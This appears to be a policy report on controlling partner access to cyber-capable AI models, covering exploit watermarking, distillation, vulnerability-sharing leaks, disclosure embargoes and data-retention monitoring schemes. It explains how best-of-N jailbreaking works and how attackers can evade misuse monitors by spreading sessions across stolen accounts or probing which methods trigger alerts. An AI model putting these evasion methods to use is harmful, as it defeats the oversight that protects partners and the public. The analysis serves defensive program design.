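| Zhang and colleagues | 4 bits | 97% recovery accuracy | 75% of bits after rewriting by five models |
| Choi and colleagues | 24 bits | Whole mark recovered every time | Whole mark recovered 0–1.6% of the time after rewriting by four strong models, 33% after a weak one |

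Identifying a partner requires getting all eight bits right. If errors are independent, a method that gets 64% of bits right will do this only about 3% of the time. Even at 89%, the best result on unchanged code, it will identify the right partner less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues' method still kept more than 82% of bits intact on two models when they renamed every variable, but they did not test full rewriting.

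Zhang and colleagues trained their method to withstand rewriting, and recovered the full four-bit mark from 46% of programs after one of the five models had rewritten them. But 4.6% of unmarked programs also matched the mark they were checking for, which is far above a one-in-a-million chance of accusing an innocent partner. Four bits can also distinguish only 16 partners. In an easier test, which involved detecting only whether code carried a mark, *SWaRL* (2026) reported that a standard accuracy score fell by 2–9% after rewriting, compared with 11–17% for two older methods.

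Choi and colleagues proved that the mark cannot survive if a rewriter works only from what a program does, because the rewriter never uses the stylistic choices that hold the mark. Real models do look at the old code, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues could still find traces. But the stronger models in Choi and colleagues' test left almost none, so better rewriting models may make tracing harder.

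A watermark is therefore most likely to catch a careless leaker or an accidental upload, and a missing mark doesn't prove anyone innocent. A mark that survives identifies the account that generated the exploit, but an intruder or a colleague may have taken the exploit from that account. In the Trenchant case, the company suspended a man who said he had no access to the stolen code, so a developer should treat a match as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

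### Training another model on the outputs

A leaked exploit attacks a particular flaw, but a large enough collection of outputs can help another model learn to find and exploit new flaws. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can also use it to copy a model's skills without permission.

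According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, which an agent also needs to find and exploit flaws. Anthropic warned that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

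Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic published a summary of this evidence, not the underlying records, and used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Whatever the answer, a partner that trained its own model on a restricted model's exploits would be spreading what the program is meant to contain.

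The largest campaigns would be hard to repeat inside a restricted-access program. A partner with 25 users would need 520,000 exchanges per user to match MiniMax's campaign. Matching DeepSeek's would take only 6,000 per user, which agents could produce during ordinary work. For example, Carlini and colleagues ran their search about a thousand times on OpenBSD alone, and each run can involve many exchanges.

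The usual warning signs also resemble a partner's normal use. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills. Carlini and colleagues, for example, searched a program for flaws by giving many agents almost the same short prompt and pointing each one at a different file. Requests to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer may be a more useful sign. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to do this, and a partner scanning its own code rarely needs it.

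Anthropic has responded to distillation by detecting it automatically, sharing technical clues with other companies, checking new accounts more strictly, and working to make outputs less useful for training. A developer can also limit how much each user can request, or give partners finished results instead of full transcripts. A distiller can learn much less from a patch alone than from a record of every step the agent took.

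An exploit is useless for attacks once everyone has fixed the flaw it targets, but it can still help train another model to write exploits. A partner therefore has a reason to delete old exploits and transcripts even after the last vulnerable machine has been updated.

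## Partners who pass access or findings on to others

Downstream sharing means passing access, outputs or findings to someone the developer didn't approve. A partner that deletes its exploits on schedule can still tell others about the flaws those exploits targeted. Sharing may break the contract, but a law can also require it, and OpenAI now permits some of it so that more organizations benefit from its models.

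Restricted AI programs are too new to have much of a record of partners passing on access or findings. Microsoft has a longer record, because it has given outside companies early details of unpatched flaws since 2008.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft launched the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) because attackers were developing exploits much faster than before. Its members are security companies that learn about a flaw shortly before Microsoft releases the patch. They use the details to update their own products, so that an antivirus program or network filter can recognize an attack from the first day. This protects the many customers who are slow to install the patch. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* reported in November 2026 that 38% of critical exposures stay unpatched for more than five days.

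Each member signs a nondisclosure agreement. In return it gets technical details and, Microsoft says, occasionally a proof-of-concept tool. The Wire China reported in 2025 that the program had about 100 members. Most heard about a patch 24 hours before its release, while a smaller vetted group could hear up to two weeks before.

In 2012 Microsoft found that one MAPP member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed the company and strengthened its controls. According to The Wire China, DPTech had disclosed information about a major Windows flaw. Removing DPTech stopped it from receiving more confidential information but did not undo that disclosure.

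Microsoft suspected other members in 2021, after Chinese state-linked groups attacked its Exchange email software. The Wire China, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft examined two Chinese companies for possible leaks, but their names never became public.

### The SharePoint attacks

In mid-May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft prepared a patch for July 8. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro division that ran the competition, said Microsoft notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7 (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*).

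The first known attacks came on July 7, a day before the patch. The patch was incomplete, and attackers could get around it. Microsoft completed the fix on July 21, after mass attacks had begun. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the attacks hit more than 400 servers. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group in China that used the flaw to spread ransomware. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The Energy Department said it knew of no sensitive or classified information that had been compromised.

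Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to build the exploits. The dates are consistent with this, since the first notice went out 13 days before the attacks. The three notices came 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, which matches the way Microsoft staggers its warnings by tier. A company that first heard on July 7 would have had only hours to pass the details on, and the attackers only hours to use them. If there was a leak, it more likely came from a company that heard earlier.

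But the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. If the attackers had found the flaw themselves and were equally likely to start on any of the roughly 53 days between the competition and the patch, there was still about a one-in-four chance that they would start in the two weeks after the first notice. The real chance may have been higher, because Microsoft releases patches on a known day each month, which gives attackers a reason to use an exploit before the fix arrives.

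The Wire China's experts also thought it significant that several groups attacked at once. The timing suggests the groups shared a source, but that source could have been a hacker who found the flaw independently and passed it around.

Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable offered another explanation in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, which quotes The Register. A researcher had used Google's Gemini model to help reproduce the exploit, and Narang said the attackers might have done something similar. This explains the later attacks better than the first ones, because nobody outside could compare the patched code with the old code until July 8. Anyone attacking on July 7 needed inside information or had to find the flaw themselves.

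Inside information could have come from Microsoft itself. ProPublica found that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years and had recently fixed bugs in the version that the hackers attacked. It is unclear whether the engineers had any connection to the attacks. Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised the team and that it was already moving the work elsewhere. If the leak came from inside Microsoft, stricter rules for MAPP members would not have stopped it.

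Microsoft has never publicly confirmed a leak. In late July 2025 it said it would review the incident and improve where it could (*Microsoft investigates potential leak in cybersecurity alert system*, 2025), but it hasn't announced what the review found. Windows Central inferred from Microsoft's changes to MAPP that it had found leaks or rogue members, but Microsoft could have made the same changes as a precaution. Childs drew a similar inference because Microsoft sent members no guidance on two related flaws, but acknowledged that its staff might have been too busy. A leak from MAPP is therefore plausible but unproven. Hidden marks in each member's copy might have shown whether there was a leak if somebody had passed on the file, but not if they had described the flaw in their own words.

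### When the law requires a partner to report

Under the changes, companies in countries that make them report vulnerabilities to the government no longer get proof-of-concept code. They get a more general written description instead, and at first they got it only when the patch came out.

The policy covers China, where a 2021 regulation issued jointly by three government bodies requires companies to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, according to The Wire China. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see these reports. A company's contract can therefore forbid it to share a flaw that the law requires it to report. The company can't expect a Chinese court to excuse it from the law because of a contract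 with Microsoft.

It is less clear how directly the rule applies to MAPP, because a member that learns about a flaw from Microsoft hasn't discovered it in the ordinary sense. The conflict would be sharper for a company using a restricted AI model, because the company would discover flaws itself, perhaps hundreds of them, and each would have its own 48-hour deadline.

Findings can also reach the state by less formal routes. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP, and 12 of them were official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database that the Ministry of State Security runs. Ten were in its top tier, whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. The security company Recorded Future concluded in 2017 that the ministry probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them. This doesn't prove that any of the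 12 passed on confidential information from Microsoft, but they had a regular channel for doing so.

Microsoft now handles the legal conflict mainly through timing. Partners under mandatory-disclosure laws get general information six hours before the patch, according to Microsoft, while other new partners get guidance 24 hours before. If a company has 48 hours to report, hearing two weeks ahead means it must tell the government at least 12 days before the patch, whereas hearing six hours ahead lets it wait until well after the patch is public. If it reports at once anyway, the government gets only a general description a few hours before the patch.

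Keeping that description vague protects less now that strong models can write exploits for known flaws, and Narang's example involved an ordinary commercial model. The short notice will probably lose less of its protective effect, because even a strong model needs some time to find the flaw and attack it.

Some experts would rather restrict Chinese members than expel them. Cary acknowledged that Microsoft has users in China to protect, though he accused the companies of abusing a trusted process. Adam Kozy of the consultancy SinaCyber thought their membership still gave the US useful insight into what China can do, but he wanted China to face consequences for betraying trust. Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cybersecurity, thought it was reasonable to choose established companies that weren't on a sanctions list.

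An AI developer can only partly copy Microsoft's graded notice. Microsoft knows about a flaw first and decides when to tell each member, but a partner running a restricted model sees a finding as soon as the model produces it. The developer could send the partner's findings to the software's maintainer first, or give the partner only finished patches. Otherwise, when deciding whether to admit a partner, it has to weigh the risk that the partner will be compelled to disclose findings, as Anthropic tries to do.

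### OpenAI's change of approach

In early June 2026, OpenAI didn't allow its cyber partners to use their special access to serve customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* ruled out reselling access, embedding the model in a product, and passing along requests from outsiders. Only approved internal users could have access, and the workspace they used could not also power anything for customers.

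Within weeks OpenAI made an exception for security vendors. On June 22 it launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets approved companies use its models in the products and services they sell. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) lists 28 initial partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. At first they could offer GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards. On August 10 OpenAI extended the program to Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The internal-use rule still applies to ordinary partners.

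OpenAI's reason is that too many defenders lack access to these models. A hospital that couldn't pass the vetting probably already buys security from a company that could, and the differential-access framework recommends reaching such defenders through their security providers.

OpenAI describes two ways to take part:

- *Product integrations* put the model behind a fixed set of tasks inside a product. The customer clicks a button to scan its code, for example, and gets back a selected result.
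- *Managed services* keep the partner's trained staff at the keyboard. They run the model for the customer, which receives the outcome.

Access to the model stays with the partner. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access "is not transferred directly to the customer". If the partner loses its approval, all its customers lose the service too.

The partner has to give its findings to the customer. Once a customer such as a hospital has the report, the partner can no longer enforce its own rules. OpenAI chose the partner and has a contract only with it. The partner chose the hospital, and the hospital will choose which of its contractors see the report.

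OpenAI may know little about these customers. A company that wants to join describes the customer need, the proposed use and what it hopes to build, according to OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner*, but OpenAI doesn't ask for a list of clients on the published form. OpenAI may also receive code or network addresses from the partner, but these don't always identify the owner. OpenAI said that safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. So the partner may be the only one who has checked that a customer is real and owns the system it wants tested.

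In June OpenAI also said it planned to work with partners to add identifiers for the systems they operate or protect. With a list of these identifiers, OpenAI could flag a request aimed at a water utility that no partner had registered. The list would also be valuable to a thief, because it would show which partners protect which systems.

In a managed service, a person can notice a suspicious customer, but the service also gathers many clients' secrets in one place. A consultant who works for 20 banks could know about unpatched flaws in all of them. A product doesn't need a consultant, but it serves far more customers, and each gets less human attention.

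A partner that offers a scanning product also has trouble telling who owns the code that customers submit. Suppose a criminal opens an account through a shell company and submits software that it claims as its own but that is mostly a free library used by thousands of companies. An honest customer might submit the same files. If the scan finds a flaw in the library, the report describes a flaw in every company's copy, and returning only a patch would still reveal it. The partner could compare submissions with public code and report any new flaw in a public library to its maintainers first. The customer would then have to wait for the details while its own systems were exposed.

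### Embargoes on open-source flaws

Maintainers of open-source software have long shared secrets with people they can't control, and some have much stricter rules than OpenAI's program. The linux-distros mailing list gives organizations that package Linux for users advance warning of security flaws. These warnings are under embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date so that everyone involved can prepare a fix. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* contains the list's rules.

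An embargo on the list can last 14 days at most, and the organizers prefer less than seven. Members may tell only colleagues who need the information to prepare the fix or, in rare cases, to protect essential systems, and those colleagues must first accept the same terms. Members can't tell their customers anything or ship the fix early, even without explanation, since the fix could reveal the flaw. MAPP members, by contrast, use what they learn to build protections for their customers, and Daybreak partners may share the finding itself.

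A member that leaks must urgently tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak. The published rules set no financial penalty, so a member that admits a leak mainly risks its reputation, while a partner under OpenAI's August contract risks unlimited liability.

The organizers also admit only members who can act on the warning. An applicant must show at least a year's record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, and someone already trusted in the community must vouch for the applicant. An organization that takes months to patch would add a possible leak without protecting its users any sooner.

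Openwall found that the two private lists it hosts handled 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, and that half became public within 6.73 days. Some embargoes ran past the limit. The longest lasted nearly 58 days and ended with a public post that called the report "AI slop".

The embargo on a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, one of the shortest, shows how easily people can mistake a coincidence for a leak. Hyunwoo Kim found the flaw, which gives anyone with a basic account full control of the machine. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, he reported it privately to the kernel's maintainers on April 30. On May 7 he told the linux-distros mailing list and asked for five days of secrecy. About four hours later the details were public, because someone else had published an exploit.

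The developer who broke the embargo said he had worked from changes to the kernel's public code, though the timing alone would have made anyone suspect a member of the list. "Anyone can read code commits," he said in Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes how kernel developers often fix a flaw in the open and keep quiet only about why the change matters. SharePoint's code isn't public, so its attackers couldn't have read the fix in advance this way. The Dirty Frag case still weakens any argument that an attack soon after a private notice must have come from someone who received it.

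AI has led some maintainers to doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. Linux kernel maintainers now tell people in their documentation to treat bugs found with AI assistance as public because, as GNOME (2026) summarizes the reasoning, attackers presumably know about them already. In May, Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the maintainers of several widely used internet address servers had reached a similar view.

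GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, called immediate disclosure "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to rush out a fix. But it cut its own disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 1. Embargoes are still in use, and Openwall's lists handled 84 more of them from June through October.

The kernel project's reasoning applies to a restricted model's findings only if other people have tools that can find the same flaws. A flaw that an ordinary model can find in an afternoon won't stay secret for long, but one that only the restricted model can find is worth keeping secret, at least until attackers get a comparable model.

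### Deciding who else to tell

Telling one more company about a finding can protect more people, but the company could also leak it. Whether telling the company helps depends on how many machines it protects, how likely it is to leak the finding, and how likely an attack is even without a leak.

Suppose a flaw affects a million machines, and the companies that already know about it can protect half of them. Let *a* be the chance of an attack before the patch if nobody else is told, *q* the chance that a new recipient leaks the flaw, and *s* the additional share of all machines that the recipient would protect. If a leak always leads to an attack, telling the recipient raises the chance of an attack to *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*, while the unprotected share falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − *s*. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the number of unprotected machines gives the expected number of machines attacked.

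| Chance of an attack anyway (*a*) | Chance the new recipient leaks (*q*) | Share it protects (*s*) | Expected machines hit if it isn't told | Expected machines hit if it is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 50,000 | 49,050 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 50,000 | 53,410 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 50,000 | 49,441 |
| 40% | 1% | 1% | 200,000 | 198,940 |

With these invented figures, telling a large security company helps slightly, but telling a small one that is just as likely to leak does harm. A developer that adds partners one at a time could therefore make things worse even if each is a genuine defender. The number of customers a partner can protect matters as well as its honesty, and the same test applies when the partner decides which customers to tell first.

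In the last row, an attack is much more likely to happen anyway, so telling the small company becomes worthwhile. As more people get models that can find the same flaws, keeping a flaw secret is less likely to prevent an attack, and early warning matters more. This is a reason to share findings more widely, but not access to the model, because a company can't use a warning about one flaw to find others.

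The third row shows why a developer might give a risky recipient less detail or shorter notice, as Microsoft does, to reduce the chance of a harmful leak. But the calculation holds only if the recipient still has time to protect its customers. If six hours isn't long enough to write and test a new filter, the warning protects nobody before the patch, so even a small chance of a leak outweighs the benefit.

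## What the developer can see of a partner's use

Every prompt a partner sends to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Someone could search that traffic for signs of a stolen account, a disloyal tester or an exploit meant for an outsider, but only if it was kept and they have permission to read it. Developers want to keep the traffic for a while, but many partners want it deleted as soon as the model answers.

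### Misuse that no single request reveals

Developers screen requests as they arrive, using a classifier, a model trained to recognize dangerous content, that scores each exchange and can block it. This works when the danger is in the wording of one request, but not when it can be seen only by reading several requests together.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, but the two together could be preparation for a break-in.

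Repetition can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, 300 of them have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of at least one success. A stored record shows that one person tried the same thing 300 times, which a filter that checks each attempt separately would treat as 300 minor oddities.

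AI agents make it easy to split up an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic reported in September 2026. One agent kept stolen credentials between sessions and delegated tasks to other agents, each of which handled only part of the attack.

Restricted-access programs need this wider view even more than ordinary services do, because partners with Red Team Access routinely ask for working exploits, a request that would be suspicious from a member of the public. To tell a tester from a thief, a monitor needs context from earlier requests, such as whether the target belongs to the partner and whether this engineer has ever worked on anything like it.

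### Why partners don't want their prompts kept

A partner's prompts contain its source code, and the model's responses describe unpatched flaws in that code. If a developer keeps 30 days of traffic from 200 partners, its log is one of the most valuable targets in the program. Deleting exploits on schedule protects a partner less if the developer still has a copy.

Companies in regulated industries have legal reasons too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers whose rules tightly limit who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. These customers must also notify all of their own customers and update contracts when they add a company that stores sensitive data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that most regulated buyers wanted zero data retention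 (ZDR).

Under ZDR, the provider promises not to store prompts or responses after it returns the answer, but there are exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years even for a ZDR customer. Anthropic also doesn't block ZDR customers from using features that need storage to work, such as batch processing. ZDR doesn't cover the data sent through these features, and an engineer who uses one may not realize this. OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

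### Anthropic's 30-day rule

By early April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to its safety roadmap. On June 9 it ended zero data retention (ZDR) as a standard option for its strongest models, which it calls covered models. In its August risk report, it said it expected the decision to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success".

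For a partner that connects directly to Anthropic, the rule works like this:

1. An administrator turns on retention for a workspace. Without it, Anthropic's servers reject requests to the model. The company's other workspaces can keep ZDR.
2. Anthropic stores each prompt and response for 30 days.
3. Automated systems search the stored text for signs of misuse, including patterns that extend across many requests.
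4. If they flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* added that the reviewers' software prevents them from copying or exporting the text.
5. A log records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter it. Eligible customers can get access records of their own and can encrypt the text with keys they manage.
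6. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the text, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The 30-day window would have covered the whole April intrusion, which lasted about two weeks, but it is much less useful against a patient insider. Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant averaged one every four or five months. An employee who used a model to make exploits at that pace would rarely make two in the same window. A developer could keep simple counts, such as how many exploits each user has requested for each target, for longer than it keeps the text. These would reveal a slow pattern without exposing any code.

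A developer may not see what a partner does with its model on a cloud platform. In June, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, required customers who wanted Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to let it share their data with Anthropic. It has since ended this sharing. AWS's *Data retention* now says that AWS keeps the text from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its staff may review it, but that Anthropic doesn't receive it. An intruder who used one stolen account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own platform would leave part of the evidence with each company.

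For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This exposes much less of a customer's data, but it can't reveal an attack made up entirely of requests that looked harmless, because nobody has kept them.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. These companies already monitored their own staff and generally accepted that somebody should monitor the model's use, but they wanted their own people to review it.

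EFS leaves the detection automated and hands the rest to the customer:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and its own rules about who may open the files.
2. Prompts and responses go into that storage. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of the stored text. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions.
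4. When they find something, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer can feed it into the system where its security team already collects alarms.
5. The security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Customers on EFS can separately choose their own storage, their own keys, and review without Anthropic's staff, so they can have quite different levels of privacy. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself.

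The customer's team is often better placed than Anthropic to investigate an alert. If the alert concerns an attack on a payment system, a bank can check in minutes whether a manager authorized it as a test, whereas Anthropic would have to ask. But the alert queue is "now yours to staff", as Help Net Security put it, so the customer needs enough people to investigate.

In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic described EFS as giving customers the same privacy as ZDR. That is true with respect to Anthropic's staff, but unlike ZDR, EFS creates a new collection of data in the customer's cloud account, which may hold weeks of source code and exploits. An intruder who takes over that account could steal this data and might also read the alerts about the intrusion.

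### Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed its own design, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system also looks for patterns across related requests. The text stays either on infrastructure that the customer controls or, in an option still in development at the time, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

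The main difference from EFS is what happens after an alert. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI automatically gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. It can't read the conversation, even when the system has flagged it. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose what evidence to share.

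Two facts may be enough to act on when an accounting firm triggers a severe cyber alert. They are much less useful when the customer is a security company that OpenAI has approved to write exploits, because its normal work might trigger the same alerts. OpenAI then has to choose between suspending a partner that may be doing its job and leaving a possible intruder connected while the partner investigates.

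Customers also have to trust that the monitoring software does only what OpenAI says it does. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses possible technical guarantees in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a chip that the server's operator can't read. Confidential computing combined with attestation could let a customer confirm which monitoring program is running before releasing any keys. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward because the customer has approved one version of the program and the developer wants to run another, possibly in a hurry.

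### Who holds what

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | Who sees an alert | Who investigates | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; eligible customers can manage their own | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule for Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS staff | AWS, on its own decision or at Anthropic's request |
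| EFS, all options on | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, which reports to Anthropic | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer, which can share evidence with OpenAI | OpenAI |

In every row, someone other than the customer can stop the service, however little of the customer's use they can read. InfoQ (2026) reported that after the government's suspension order in June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. This didn't require anyone to read prompts. A developer with limited visibility can still close an account, but it's harder to know which one to close.

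### What applies in December 2026

EFS entered public beta on November 23 for eligible customers, but it doesn't yet support Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper that month. The paper doesn't appear to be public, and it is unclear how far the rollout has got. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public, and outsiders still can't judge how well the system separates OpenAI's staff from the text. Anthropic published a white paper in June, but it covers the 30-day rule.

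Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR until EFS is ready for them. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts through December 31. Anthropic had called 30-day retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests, but weeks later it offered the exemption to some of its largest customers. This leaves some large companies' use without that check for months. The gap is less serious than it would be for a restricted model, because the filters on individual requests still apply and Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos.

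The rules for Mythos are stricter. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day retention minimum to Mythos 5.2 from November 9, on every platform that offers the model. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option is listed only for Fable models, and a Mythos partner can have ZDR only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it. Anthropic's published rules don't list which Cyber Verification Program partners are exempt.

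It is less clear whether Mythos partners can use EFS. Anthropic has mostly presented it as a way for regulated companies to use Fable. But FIS, a payments technology company that tests Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing, said EFS "expands that work" by keeping the data in FIS's account and sending alerts to its own team. FIS may expect to use EFS with Mythos, or it may have meant its wider use of Claude.

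### Why most alerts are false

Whoever receives the alerts will spend most of their time on false ones, because serious misuse is rare. If 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, a monitor that catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts will be true.

In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

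*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching every malicious session would add only one true alert to the nine, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in 111,000.

Investigating 1,009 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 250 hours. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers would do all that work. EFS would divide it among the customers, and with 200 customers, each would get about five alerts. But the nine real alerts can go to at most nine customers, so at least 191 security teams would get only false alarms. Such a team may well start closing alerts without reading the transcripts.

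Grouping sessions by account can greatly change the odds. Suppose the million sessions come from 5,000 accounts with 200 sessions each, and an intruder has taken over one account and used it for all 10 malicious sessions. An account without an intruder averages 0.2 false alarms, so three or more in the same account are unusual. The developer could ignore single flags and investigate only accounts whose number of flags passes a threshold.

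| What triggers an investigation | Where the 10 malicious sessions are | Real cases found | Innocent cases investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged session | Anywhere | 9 sessions | About 1,000 sessions |
| Three flags in one account | All in one account | 1 account, almost certainly | About 6 accounts |
| Four flags in one account | All in one account | 1 account, almost certainly | 0.3 accounts on average |
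| Three flags in one account | One in each of 10 accounts | 0.16 accounts on average | About 6 accounts |

The last row shows how an attacker could defeat the rule. If the attacker has 10 stolen accounts and uses each one once, there is about an 85% chance that the threshold catches none of them. The monitor would then have to group sessions in some other way, such as by the software they target. If the accounts belong to different partners, it can do this when the developer holds all the text, but not when each partner stores its own text and the monitor is confined to one partner's storage.

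The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across accounts. In a restricted-access program they won't be, because professional testers' ordinary work looks alarming. If 100 of the 5,000 accounts belong to testers whose innocent sessions trigger the monitor 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, about 57 of those accounts will reach even the four-flag threshold. A better test compares each account with its own past activity and with the projects its owner has registered. The partner has to supply the list of projects, so an honest partner can make the monitor much more accurate.

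### When the partner is the suspect

Alerting the partner works well against an outside intruder, because the partner is a victim and wants to know. It works less well against an insider, and it can fail completely if the insider is the one who reads the alerts. At Trenchant, Williams was the thief and also oversaw the investigator looking into the theft.

The problem is worse if the partner's leaders direct the misuse, for instance because a government has ordered them to build exploits for it. Under EFS, the organization misusing the model would also hold the text, the keys and the alerts, and would write the report to Anthropic. It could describe a real attack as an authorized test. Because roughly 99% of alerts are false, nearly all honest reports would look the same.

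The alerts might even help a dishonest partner. A partner that tries an attack in several ways and gets alerts for only some of them learns which methods the monitor misses. A developer could reduce this risk by delaying alerts or sending a few of them elsewhere first, but honest partners would then learn about a stolen account later.

OpenAI's design gives the developer a little more information in this situation. OpenAI would know that a partner had triggered 10 severe alerts in a month, whatever the partner said about them. It could demand an explanation or suspend the account, but it couldn't check the explanation. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can read the flagged text, which is the best evidence available short of inspecting the partner's premises, though the text alone may not show an attack's purpose.

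A tamper-evident log would stop a partner from quietly rewriting its records. For each exchange, the developer's server computes a hash, the short fingerprint that Anthropic also uses for unpublished flaws, and mixes in the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *exchange*ₙ).

*H* is the hash function, and the server adds random characters to each exchange, as with a short vulnerability report. Because each hash depends on the one before, changing or removing one exchange changes every later hash. The developer keeps the hashes while the partner keeps the text, and in an investigation the partner has to produce text that matches the hashes. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for a million exchanges take up only 32 megabytes.

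Such a log can't force a partner to hand over anything, but a dishonest partner would have to either hand over the real text or visibly fail to. The log would also fit existing practice, since Anthropic already uses an unalterable log to protect customers from its own reviewers, and one of its features compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) briefly keeps hashes derived from customers' requests. A partner could object that even hashes reveal when its staff work and how much they use the model, although the developer needs similar records to bill it.

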